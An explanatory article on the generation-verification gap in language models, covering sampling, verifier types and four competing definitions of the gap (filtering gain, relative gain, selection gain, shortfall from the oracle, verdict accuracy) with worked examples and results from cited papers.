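# Defining and measuring the generation-verification gap in language models

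## Generating an answer and checking one

A generation-verification gap is a difference between how well a language model produces correct answers and how well a model recognises them. For example, a model may wrongly answer "What is the capital of France?" but answer correctly when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) introduce the gap with this pair of questions and note that researchers use the same name for differences in mathematical reasoning, programming and literary taste. Measuring such a gap requires answers that differ from one another, a model to produce them, something to judge them, and an independent way of knowing which are right.

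### Why repeated attempts differ

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them, a procedure called sampling. An unlucky draw early in a solution can change everything after it, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

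The sampling temperature controls how much the attempts vary. Before the conversion, the software divides every score $z$ by the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of about 67% and the bottom one 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 87% and 2%, and raising it to 2 gives 51% and 19%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top token (greedy decoding), which should produce the same answer on every attempt. Answers from commercial services still vary a little. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums.

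A verifier can only help where the candidates differ in quality. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that greedy decoding leaves nothing to choose between. They sampled 128 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, ran small Qwen3 models at temperatures up to 1.2, with 1,024 attempts per question at each setting above zero. The average accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed with temperature, but the set of hard problems it solved at least once did. It solved one problem from a 2025 American mathematics competition twice in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and never at 0.9. That single case proves little, since a model with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 would fail all 1,024 attempts about one time in seven. Stronger evidence is that going from 1,024 to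 13,312 attempts at one temperature solved no further problems in that competition, while spreading attempts over several temperatures did.

Experimenters can no longer always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature. OpenAI's *Graders* rules out changing the temperature for reasoning models that grade answers. An experiment designed for a temperature of 0.7 would have to be changed to run on these models.

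### Generator, verifier and grader

The generator is the model that produces candidate answers to a problem. The verifier is the model or procedure that judges a candidate without seeing the reference answer. The grader uses the reference answer or a rule to decide whether an answer counts as correct for the experiment.

A small example from Song and colleagues involves a generator, a grader and a verifier. The problem is to find how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The generator writes five solutions, of which three arrive at $10, one at $6 and one at $8. The grader has the reference answer, $10, and scores the generator's accuracy as 60%. The verifier has only the problem and the solutions. It accepts two of the $10 solutions and the $8 one, which added a bonus that isn't in the problem, and rejects the third $10 solution and the $6 one. Two of the three accepted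 solutions are right, so accuracy after filtering is 66.7%. Song and colleagues define the gap as this increase, here 6.7 percentage points, but the name is also used for other quantities. Filtering improved accuracy even though only three of the verifier's five verdicts were right, which is no better than the generator's own accuracy.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) expresses the same separation in symbols. A generator (called a "solver" in the paper) maps a problem $x$ to a solution $y$. A verifier $V(x,y)$ returns 1 or 0 as its judgement of whether $y$ is correct, which may be mistaken. The standard for scoring that judgement is a correctness indicator $c(x,y)$, which equals 1 if $y$ belongs to the set of correct solutions to $x$ and 0 otherwise.

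The field uses "verifier" and "grader" more loosely. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, count rule-based checks of an answer as verifiers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as any logic that scores some aspect of an AI system's performance, whether a program, a model or a person applies it. A language model can fill either role, depending on what information it is given and what its verdict is used for. A model that compares candidates with a reference solution is a grader in the sense used here, even if its developers call it a judge or a verifier.

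Unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check its output, can serve as a verifier or a grader. They are a verifier when a programmer uses them to choose among candidate programs, and a grader when they are the hidden tests that determine a benchmark score. If an experimenter uses the same tests for both, the verifier always agrees with the grader, so the result doesn't measure anyone's ability to judge code.

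### Forms a verifier can take

The simplest verifier is a language model prompted to say whether a solution is correct, yes or no. This takes little compute, but it can't rank two solutions that both get a yes. A numerical score allows ranking, and it can be either a mark from 1 to 10 that the model writes or the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" or "Correct".

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine the two approaches. They ask for a rating on a 20-level scale and average the levels, weighting each by its probability. They tested this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. An ordinary judge, which reports only its most probable score, gave tied scores in 27% of cases. With 20 score levels instead of one, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt got the higher score rose from 73.1% to 77.5%, a modest gain that required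 no extra training.

A verifier can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) give an example that involves two streaming services costing $10 each, less 20%. The candidate solution overlooked the word "each" and counted $8 for the pair instead of $16. A model trained to output only a score rated this solution at 0.999 out of 1, while a verifier that wrote out its reasoning found the error and rated it at 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to support their argument, but their wider results also favor the reasoning verifier. On harder mathematics problems, it matched the score-only model's best result with 6.4 times fewer candidates. Each check takes more computation, however, because the verifier has to generate the written reasoning.

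Other verifiers compare two candidates at a time. Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which the verifier picked the better of each pair. A model may favour whichever candidate comes first in the prompt, so Kwok and colleagues arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first place and once in second. They then compare every candidate with only a few leaders. For 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. A comparison produces a winner even when all the candidates are wrong, so it is better suited to choosing the best answer than to deciding whether to trust one.

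The score-only model in Tim's case was a trained reward model, which is a language model trained further on solutions labelled right or wrong to return a number. V and colleagues distinguish outcome reward models, which judge the final answer, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Step labels are expensive to collect by hand, so many researchers infer them, counting a step as good if a model can reach the right final answer from that point within a fixed number of tries.

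Finally, the verifier may be an ordinary program, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) examined proofs that language models wrote in Rocq, a system that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. The models did well on small proofs and less well on longer ones. "Verification" in that title means proving that software is correct, with the language model as the generator and Rocq as the verifier. A proof checker will not overlook a word as Tim's scorer did, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses what people wanted to prove. Simpler rules can be brittle. V and colleagues mention a check that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

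### Why people measure the gap

The gap matters most immediately for picking the best of several answers. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of every system on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard and found that a perfect selector would solve 98.9% of the tasks; they report a score of 86.5% with their actual verifier. The gap also affects whether a model can learn from itself. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure in which a model samples many answers, rates them itself and then trains on the ones it rated highest. The procedure adds no outside information, so any improvement must come from judgements the model could already make but did not use when it wrote its answers. Finally, the gap matters for human control. People who train a model on their own feedback have to be able to tell good output from bad, and they often cannot do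 so for long programs or obscure factual claims. If checking is easier than doing, people or weaker AI systems might still supervise a system that outperforms them, although that depends on whether checking is easier because of the task or only for the particular model.

### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp identified a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. One is to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that every clause is true. Checking a proposed assignment takes a single pass through the formula, but finding one may mean searching a space that doubles with each added variable and exceeds a billion assignments at 30 variables. The P versus NP question, which is still unsolved, is whether a fast general method exists for finding solutions to these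 problems.

For language models this is mostly an analogy. Huang and colleagues establish one exact link: finding the response that a model considers most probable is, in the worst case, as hard as the problems in this family, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. But a probable response is not necessarily correct. The analogy does not apply to factual recall, because searching cannot recover the name of a capital city that one has forgotten. Davidson and colleagues trace the factual gap to the distinction psychologists have long made between recalling a name and recognising it in a list.

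In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to generate solutions and another to check them. They collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, the GSM8K dataset, and briefly trained a GPT-3 model on the training portion. This generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. Each solution was labelled correct if its final answer was right, even if its reasoning was faulty, and a second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to predict correctness. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier chose one. This improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

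Cobbe and colleagues described verification as generally simpler than generation, but two of their findings complicate that claim. With the smaller of their models, accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell, apparently because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rated highly. A small verifier also worked well with a large generator, which they took as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than checking the reasoning. The scores are now out of date, since they come from models that struggled with problems a bright middle-school pupil can solve, but the method of sampling many answers and ranking them is still in use.

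In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (telling whether an answer has flaws) and critiquing (putting a flaw into words). To measure all three on one scale, they had the model write two answers, let either its discriminator or its critiques choose between them, and measured how much better the chosen answer was than an average one. Choosing with the discriminator helped on every task that the models could do at all. Whether discriminating or critiquing worked better depended on the task. On summarisation and the logical-formula problem, the models detected poor answers better than they could explain what was wrong with them, but critiques did better on addition problems and a reading-comprehension test. The design slightly favoured critiques, because a human or a program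 removed the invalid ones, while the discriminator had no such help. These models, too, have long since been superseded.

In work first circulated in late 2024, Song and colleagues formally defined the "generation-verification gap" as the generator's accuracy after the verifier has filtered or reweighted its answers, minus its accuracy before. Saunders and colleagues had already measured something similar when they let a discriminator choose between two answers. Other researchers use the same name for different quantities.

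## Four quantities that go by the same name

In the babysitting example, the generator was right in three of its five answers, and the verifier accepted three answers, of which two were right. The generation-verification gap is 6.7 percentage points, 33.3 points or zero, depending on the definition. The 6.7 points are the improvement from using the verifier and the 33.3 points are the improvement still missing, so a better verifier would raise the first number and lower the second. "A large gap" in a paper may therefore mean that checking works well or that it works badly.

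### Gain from filtering

Song and colleagues start from a utility function $u(x,y)$, which for mathematics problems equals 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The accuracy of a generator $f$ is then its average utility:

$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\,[u(x,y)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over the answers that the generator samples for a question and then over questions. The verifier $g$ gives each answer a score, and a weight function $w$ turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Multiplying the generator's probability for each answer by the answer's weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each question again add up to 1, produces a new distribution of answers, $f_w$. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two distributions:

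$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

Plain filtering gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. In the example, each of the three accepted answers then has a third of the probability, and accuracy rises from 3/5 to 2/3.

The definition also allows softer weights, such as $\exp(s/\beta)$ for an answer with score $s$. These weights correspond to reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and scores of 1 and 0, an accepted answer counts 2.7 times as much as a rejected one. With the same verdicts, accuracy in the babysitting example then rises by only 3.4 points, to 63.4%.

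For a single question, a little algebra turns the gain into

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $\text{Cov}(w,u)$ is the covariance between weight and correctness: the average of their product minus the product of their averages. In the example this is 2/5 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 1/25, and dividing by the average weight of 3/5 gives 1/15, or 6.7 points. The gain is positive whenever right answers tend to get more weight than wrong ones. The verifier need not even be right about most answers.

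A reported gain is hard to interpret without the acceptance rule. Song and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model judge its own GSM8K answers, using the probability it gave to the word "Correct" as the score. Accepting every answer that scored at least 0.7 produced a gain of 3.7 points, raising the cut-off to 0.8 produced 6.1, and keeping the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question produced 7.4. Experimenters also need a rule for questions on which the verifier rejects every answer, because the filtered distribution is then undefined. One option is to use the unfiltered answers and count the gain as zero.

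This quantity is useful to a developer considering training a model on its own best answers. If training reproduced the filtered distribution perfectly, accuracy would rise by the gain from filtering. Song and colleagues add an error term for imperfect training. They prefer this measure to comparing accuracy before and after training, which also reflects other effects. In their experiments, two models improved by more than the filtering gain after one round of training, because it had also taught them the required answer format.

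### Absolute and relative gain

Filtering cannot raise accuracy above 100%, so the gain can never exceed the generator's error rate. If a generator is already right 99% of the time, even a perfect verifier adds only 1 percentage point, far less than the mediocre verifier adds in the babysitting example. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be subtle, as Song and colleagues point out, so removing them may take a very strong verifier.

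For this reason they also define a relative gain. Write $p(x)$ for the generator's accuracy on question $x$ and $p_w(x)$ for its accuracy after filtering. The relative gain divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, and then averages over questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{p_w(x)-p(x)}{1-p(x)}\right]$$

In the babysitting example, filtering gained 6.7 of a possible 40 points, so the relative gain is 16.7%. A perfect verifier would score 100% on any question that the generator gets right only some of the time. The ratio is undefined for questions that the generator always gets right, so these also need a rule.

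The absolute and relative versions can rank models in opposite orders. When Qwen-1.5 models wrote out their reasoning and then accepted or rejected their own GSM8K answers, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points (14.1% in relative terms) and the 72-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points (21.8%). The larger model started from a higher accuracy, 75% against 53%, so it had less room to improve, and its gain was a larger share of that room.

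The relative figure cannot be calculated from the published averages. Dividing the smaller model's 4.1 points by its average room for improvement of 46.8 points gives 8.7% rather than 14.1%, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. The absolute and relative gains can even have opposite signs. When the same model rated its answers from 1 to 10 and Song and colleagues kept those rated 9 or higher, the absolute gain was 0.7 points and the relative gain was −0.35%.

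Questions that the generator nearly always gets right can cause such a reversal. Suppose that 127 of 128 answers to a question are correct, and the verifier keeps 64 answers, including the wrong one. Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, but the error rate doubles, so the relative gain is −100%. On another question, half the answers are correct and the verifier keeps only correct ones, so accuracy rises by 50 points and the relative gain is 100%. Averaged over the two questions, accuracy rises by 24.6 points, but the relative gain is zero. The relative gain on a single question can never exceed 100% but can fall far below −100%, so wrongly rejecting correct answers to a few easy questions can outweigh useful filtering on many others.

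The choice between the two versions affects one of Song and colleagues' main findings. They report that, with certain verification methods, the relative gain grows with training compute, while the absolute gain shows no clear trend. The table gives their figures for four neighbouring sizes of Qwen-1.5 models, which rated answers from 1 to 10 with a cut-off of 8. These figures show where some of the growth comes from.

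| Parameters | Generator accuracy | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% |

Between the smallest and the largest of these models, the absolute gain fell slightly and the relative gain rose, with a dip at 7 billion parameters. The relative gain rose because the larger models had less room for improvement. If their remaining mistakes were harder to spot, as Song and colleagues argue, then keeping the absolute gain nearly steady took better checking. But the rise in relative gain does not establish this on its own, since it would also occur if the mistakes were equally easy to spot and the verifier removed the same number of points from a smaller total.

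### Selection gain

Many applications need one answer, not a filtered pool. In the appendix to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compare two accuracies: that of a single sampled answer, and that of the answer a verifier chooses from $n$ candidates. They speak of a positive generation-verification gap whenever the chosen answer is right more often. The size of the gap is then

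$$\text{selection gain} = \mathbb{E}\,[u(x,y_{\text{chosen}})] - J(f)$$

with the average taken over questions and over the candidates sampled for them.

The babysitting verifier accepts three answers without ranking them, so choosing one requires a tie-breaking rule. Picking at random gives a two-in-three chance of a right answer and a selection gain of 6.7 points, the same as the gain from filtering. Always picking the first accepted answer would have returned a correct one, for a gain of 40 points, while always picking the last would have returned the incorrect $8 solution, for a loss of 60. On one question such differences are luck, and they average out over many questions unless the order of the answers is related to their quality. A verifier that gives finer scores produces fewer ties, and its top-scoring answer may be right much more often than its accepted answers are on average.

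Selection gain also depends on the number of candidates. Suppose the generator's accuracy and the verifier's acceptance rates are the same as in the example, and a candidate is selected at random if the verifier accepts none. The gain is then zero with one candidate, 4.0 points with two, and 6.5 with five. As the number of candidates grows, it approaches 6.7 points, the gain from filtering.

Shafayat and colleagues call the accuracy of the chosen answer "verification accuracy", although the phrase suggests the share of verdicts that are right. If all the candidates are wrong, a verifier that rejects every one makes no mistakes, but the accuracy of the chosen answer is zero.

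Their verifier is also unusual because it takes a majority vote, choosing the most frequent final answer without examining any solution. On two years of the AIME and on the AMC, both American mathematics competitions, the majority answer among 32 attempts was right more often than a single attempt was on average. In the babysitting example the majority answer is $10, so voting produces a selection gain of 40 points, six times that of the verifier that examined the solutions. A positive selection gain therefore shows that the candidates contain usable information about which answer is right, but not that any model can recognise a correct solution.

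Selection gain is the natural quantity for someone deciding whether to pay for extra attempts. It measures the improvement users would notice for a stated number of candidates and method of choosing among them.

### Shortfall from the oracle

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, cite Song and colleagues for the name but subtract in the other direction. Their baseline is the oracle, the imagined verifier that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. For $N$ questions with $K$ answers each, let $u_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $j$ to question $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i$ be the number of the chosen answer. The gap is

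$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j u_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_{i c_i}$$

The first term is pass@$K$, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the second the success rate. At least one of the five babysitting answers is right, so the oracle scores 100%. Picking an accepted answer at random scores 66.7%, so the shortfall is 33.3 points.

Shortfall and selection gain divide the same total between them:

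$$\text{pass@}K - \text{pass@}1 = \text{selection gain} + \text{shortfall}$$

In the example, the 40-point difference between one random answer and the oracle consists of a selection gain of 6.7 points and a shortfall of 33.3 points. If the candidates stay the same, changing the verifier can only raise the selection gain by reducing the shortfall by the same amount.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a larger example on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 42.9% right with its first answer, and 81.0% of the questions had at least one right answer among 100 attempts. Having the model check its own answers raised accuracy to 43.1%, a selection gain of 0.2 points and a shortfall of 37.9. Weaver, their weighted combination of many verifiers, reached 72.1%, a selection gain of 29.2 points and a shortfall of 8.9. In both cases the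 gain and the shortfall add up to 38.1 points, the difference between 81.0% and 42.9%. Weaver therefore has a much larger gap than self-checking if the gap is the selection gain, as Shafayat and colleagues define it, but a much smaller one if it is the shortfall, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it.

Percentages add another ambiguity because they can mean either percentage points or a share of the gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that Weaver closes the gap by 16.0% for 70-billion-parameter models. This figure is in percentage points, the difference between Weaver's average accuracy on four benchmarks (87.6%) and that of majority voting (71.6%). The oracle averaged 91.9%, so Weaver closed about 79% of the 20.3-point gap between majority voting and the oracle.

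*From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research code, reports scores for a single attempt and for the best of five. GPT-4o scored 35.3% and 48.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.8% and 42.2%. A verifier choosing among the five attempts could therefore add at most 12.9 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for Claude. When each model served as its own verifier, it gained some of these points but remained well below its best-of-five score. If a verifier raised GPT-4o's score to 40%, for instance, the 12.9 points would divide into a selection gain of 4.7 and a shortfall of 8.2, and the share captured would be 36%.

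That share resembles the relative gain of Song and colleagues, but it is divided by the distance to the oracle's score rather than the distance to 100%. The two are equal in the babysitting example, where the oracle scores 100%. On GPQA Diamond, Weaver closed 77% of the distance to the oracle and 51% of the distance to a perfect score.

The shortfall measures how much a better verifier could add without changing the generator, which is useful to someone building verifiers. Its weakness as a score for the verifier is that it also changes with the generator and the number of attempts. With fresh answers in the babysitting proportions, the same verifier has no shortfall when it is given one candidate, a shortfall of 20 points with two and 32.5 with five, because extra attempts help the oracle more than they help the verifier.

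The shortfall can also shrink when pass@$k$ falls, because that lowers the oracle's score even if the verifier's choices are no better. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a Qwen-1.5 model on the answers it had itself accepted. Over the rounds, pass@$k$ rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, as the model lost some of its rare correct answers.

### Verdict accuracy against answer accuracy

The three quantities so far compare one set of answers with another. Davidson and colleagues instead compare how often a model answers a question correctly with how often it judges a proposed answer correctly. They test the same facts in both ways. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer to $x$ and $\tilde{y}$ a plausible wrong one. With the notation slightly simplified, answer accuracy and verdict accuracy are

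$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\,[P(y^*\mid x)]$$

$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\,[(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept}\mid x,y^*) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject}\mid x,\tilde{y})]$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the proposed answer is wrong. The uncorrected gap is $U_V - U_G$.

Unlike the generator, the verifier has only two possible replies, so it can do well by guessing. If 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, accepting everything yields a verdict accuracy of 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a verifier that always gives the likelier verdict:

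$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.5, $U_V$ is the balanced accuracy and the correction is 50 points.

The correction changes the results for weak models. In tests on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, the largest GPT-5.4 model had an answer accuracy of 45% and a balanced verdict accuracy of 73%, a gap of 28 points. The smallest had an answer accuracy of zero and a balanced verdict accuracy of 39%, so its gap of 39 points was the largest in the family. After the correction, the largest model's verdicts score 23 points above guessing and the smallest model's score 11 points below.

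The corrected score should not simply replace $U_V$ in the subtraction. With equal numbers of right and wrong proposals, a perfect verifier has a corrected score of 50 points, while a perfect generator scores 100. Subtracting the generator's score from the verifier's would give a flawless model a gap of −50 points. Reporting the two scores side by side or dividing the corrected score by its maximum avoids this problem.

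The measured gap also grows, for the same model and the same facts, when the experimenter picks more obviously wrong answers for the model to reject. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London".

In a second version of the definition, the wrong proposals come from the model itself, so their share of all proposals is the generator's error rate, $1 - U_G$. The gap is then verdict accuracy on the model's own answers minus answer accuracy. This version fits the babysitting example, where the verifier accepted two of the three right answers and rejected one of the two wrong ones. Three of its five verdicts were right, so verdict accuracy is 60%. Answer accuracy is also 60%, so the gap is zero. Balanced accuracy, the average of 2/3 and 1/2, is 58.3%.

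A verifier that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the generator, so its difference is always zero. A verifier that rejects every answer is right whenever the generator is wrong. If the generator is right 20% of the time, this verifier has a verdict accuracy of 80% and a difference of 60 points, even though it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A large positive difference on the model's own answers to hard questions may therefore reflect only a tendency to reject, so the correction for the more likely verdict is essential.

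Verdict accuracy is the right measure when people give a model a claim and ask whether it is true. There is no pool of candidates to choose from, and each wrong verdict misinforms the person who asked. Davidson and colleagues call this the "search-engine lens".

### Converting one quantity into another

The gain from filtering equals the selection gain if the system picks at random among the accepted answers and the verifier accepts at least one answer to every question. If the system takes the top-scoring answer, the two can differ widely. Readers can convert selection gain into shortfall if a paper also reports pass@1 and pass@$K$ for the same candidates. The conversion requires pass@$K$ for the same number of attempts.

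None of the other quantities can be calculated from verdict accuracy alone. The table shows three verifiers for the five babysitting answers. Each gets three of the five verdicts right, so its verdict accuracy is 60% and its difference from answer accuracy is zero. The shortfall is calculated for a random pick among the accepted answers.

| Answers accepted | Gain from filtering | Shortfall | Balanced accuracy |
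|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 points | 40 points | 50% |
| Two right, one wrong | 6.7 points | 33.3 points | 58.3% |
| One right | 40 points | 0 points | 66.7% |

The verifier that accepts a single right answer is ideal for a system that has to return one solution, but it would be poor at grading answers because it rejects two of the three correct ones. Calculating the gain from a verifier's verdicts requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, as well as the generator's accuracy.

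Even then, the result can depend on how precision is averaged. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* defines "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy, which for a single question is the gain from filtering. Across several questions, the two are equal only if precision is calculated for each question and then averaged. Suppose a generator writes ten answers to each of two questions, getting eight right on the easy one and two right on the hard one. The verifier accepts all ten easy answers and five hard ones, of which one is right. On each question, the accepted answers are right as often as the full set, so the gain from filtering is zero. But when the two questions are pooled, nine of the 15 accepted answers are right, or 60%, compared with 50% of all 20 answers, an apparent gain of 10 points. This gain appears because the verifier accepts fewer answers to the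 hard question. That may help a system decide when to decline to answer, but it does not help it choose between two solutions to the same problem.

If every candidate is wrong, no filter or choice can help, and even the oracle fails. The gain and shortfall are then both zero whether the verifier rejects all the candidates or confidently accepts them, so only its verdicts show the difference. Shafayat and colleagues produced an extreme case when they trained a model to agree with its own majority answer. After long training on a difficult dataset, it gave the same final answer to almost every problem. Selecting among identical candidates changes nothing, so the selection gain and shortfall would both be close to zero, even though the model was nearly always wrong.

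## Whether the gap belongs to the task or to the model

"Checking is easier than doing" can be a claim about a task, meaning that a solution takes less work to check than to find, whoever does the work. It can also be a claim about a model, meaning that the model judges answers to certain questions better than it produces them. Neither claim implies the other. A model may fail at a check that a simple program could perform. It may also recognise the name of a capital city better than it recalls it, although both take almost no computation. All the quantities defined so far describe particular models on particular questions, but people often cite them as evidence about tasks.

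### What the theory of computation covers

The P versus NP question concerns how fast the best possible method can solve a problem as the problem gets larger. It has no bearing on whether a given language model uses the best method for solving or checking. NP also includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory cannot show that checking is easy in general.

Outside that class, checking can be harder than generating. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes may require factoring it. Both checks become easier if the producer also supplies evidence, such as a proof that the program halts or the two primes.

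The AI researcher Jason Wei gives more everyday cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A finished crossword takes far less time to check than to fill in. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and thorough unit tests do much the same for a program. How hard checking is therefore depends on what the checker has available as well as on the task. In a gap experiment the grader has the answer key and the verifier does not, so an experimenter can't judge how hard the verifier's job is from how easy the answers are to score.

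### Sudoku

Song and colleagues tested a task that should, in theory, be easier to verify than to solve. They gave models 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid, each with one solution, and had them reason in writing both when solving and when checking. Checking a solution means confirming that each of the four rows, four columns and four boxes contains the digits 1 to 4, and that the clues are unchanged. The formal result that Sudoku is hard to solve applies to grids of growing size. A 4×4 grid has only 288 valid fillings, so a program could solve any of these puzzles by trying each one. Still, twelve small checks should be easier than a search. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

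| Model | Generator accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.66% | 0.57% | −0.09 |
| Qwen-2, 1.5 billion | 0.62% | 0.66% | 0.04 |
| Qwen-2, 7 billion | 2.09% | 2.02% | −0.07 |
| Qwen-2, 72 billion | 8.82% | 25.81% | 16.99 |
| Yi-1.5, 34 billion | 4.48% | 2.73% | −1.75 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 1.63% | 0.79% | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 1.68% | 7.18% | 5.50 |

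Filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model but did not improve the accuracy of the three smaller ones. All four models attempted the same puzzles, so the gain cannot depend on the task alone.

The gain also depends on how many right answers the model generates, so it is not a pure measure of checking skill either. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right grids and 20% of wrong ones, and all the puzzles are equally hard. It would raise the smallest model's accuracy from 0.66% to 2.6%, a gain of 2 points, and the largest model's from 8.82% to 27.9%, a gain of 19. Much of the largest model's advantage could therefore come from its better generation. But the smaller models gained less than the few points this mediocre verifier would have given them.

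The two Llama models make a cleaner comparison because they solve the puzzles at almost the same rate. Filtering quadrupled one model's accuracy and halved the other's. The Yi model produced correct grids more than twice as often as either Llama model, but filtering by its own verdicts made its answers worse.

Song and colleagues found the Sudoku failures surprising because the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 models gained from checking their GSM8K answers, even though solving and checking seem closer in difficulty there. They suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a Sudoku, so only the largest models could work out how to do it. They describe this explanation as mostly after the fact, but it fits the results better than one based on computational difficulty, which would predict a larger benefit on Sudoku than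 on GSM8K.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues divide gaps by what the model is judging. Their computational kind includes Sudoku, mathematics and programming. They say that for many such problems, finding a solution is provably harder than checking one, although for problems in NP this is still a conjecture. Experimenters can measure a computational gap cleanly because a rule or a reference answer determines which solutions are correct. Tracing the gap to its source is much harder, since a model's reasoning seems to draw on a large number of scattered training examples. That makes Song and colleagues' explanation of the Sudoku results difficult to test.

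A factual gap is the gap between recalling a fact and recognising it. It is as easy to score as a computational gap and much easier to trace, because a researcher can invent a fact, train a model on it and then test the model. Neither task requires the model to work anything out, but they differ in form. A model has to get every digit right to state a share price, but only has to choose between yes and no to judge one.

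Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on them. The models learned to verify each fact before they could state it, and with further training the gap usually closed. Since the questions stayed the same while the gap opened and closed, this gap belonged to a stage in the model's training. (Song and colleagues found almost no gain from filtering answers to trivia questions, but that is a different quantity.)

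The third kind is aesthetic. A reader can recognise the quality of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it, and language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. There is no answer key here, so someone has to supply the correctness value $u(x,y)$ that all the earlier formulas depend on, and reasonable judges disagree about it. An experimenter can replace it with the preferences of a panel, but then the result measures agreement with that panel. Many tasks that people want AI systems to do well, such as giving advice or planning research, are at least partly like this.

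### Which tasks repay checking

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* comes closer to isolating the effect of the task because it averages results over many verifiers, covering 37 models and nine benchmarks. Verification helped most on GSM8K, the AIME competition, Sudoku and 3SAT, a version of the logical-formula problem. It helped less on matrix multiplication and on four sets of questions that require common sense or specialist knowledge. The gains were small on every task when models checked their own answers, so the differences between tasks come mainly from models checking one another.

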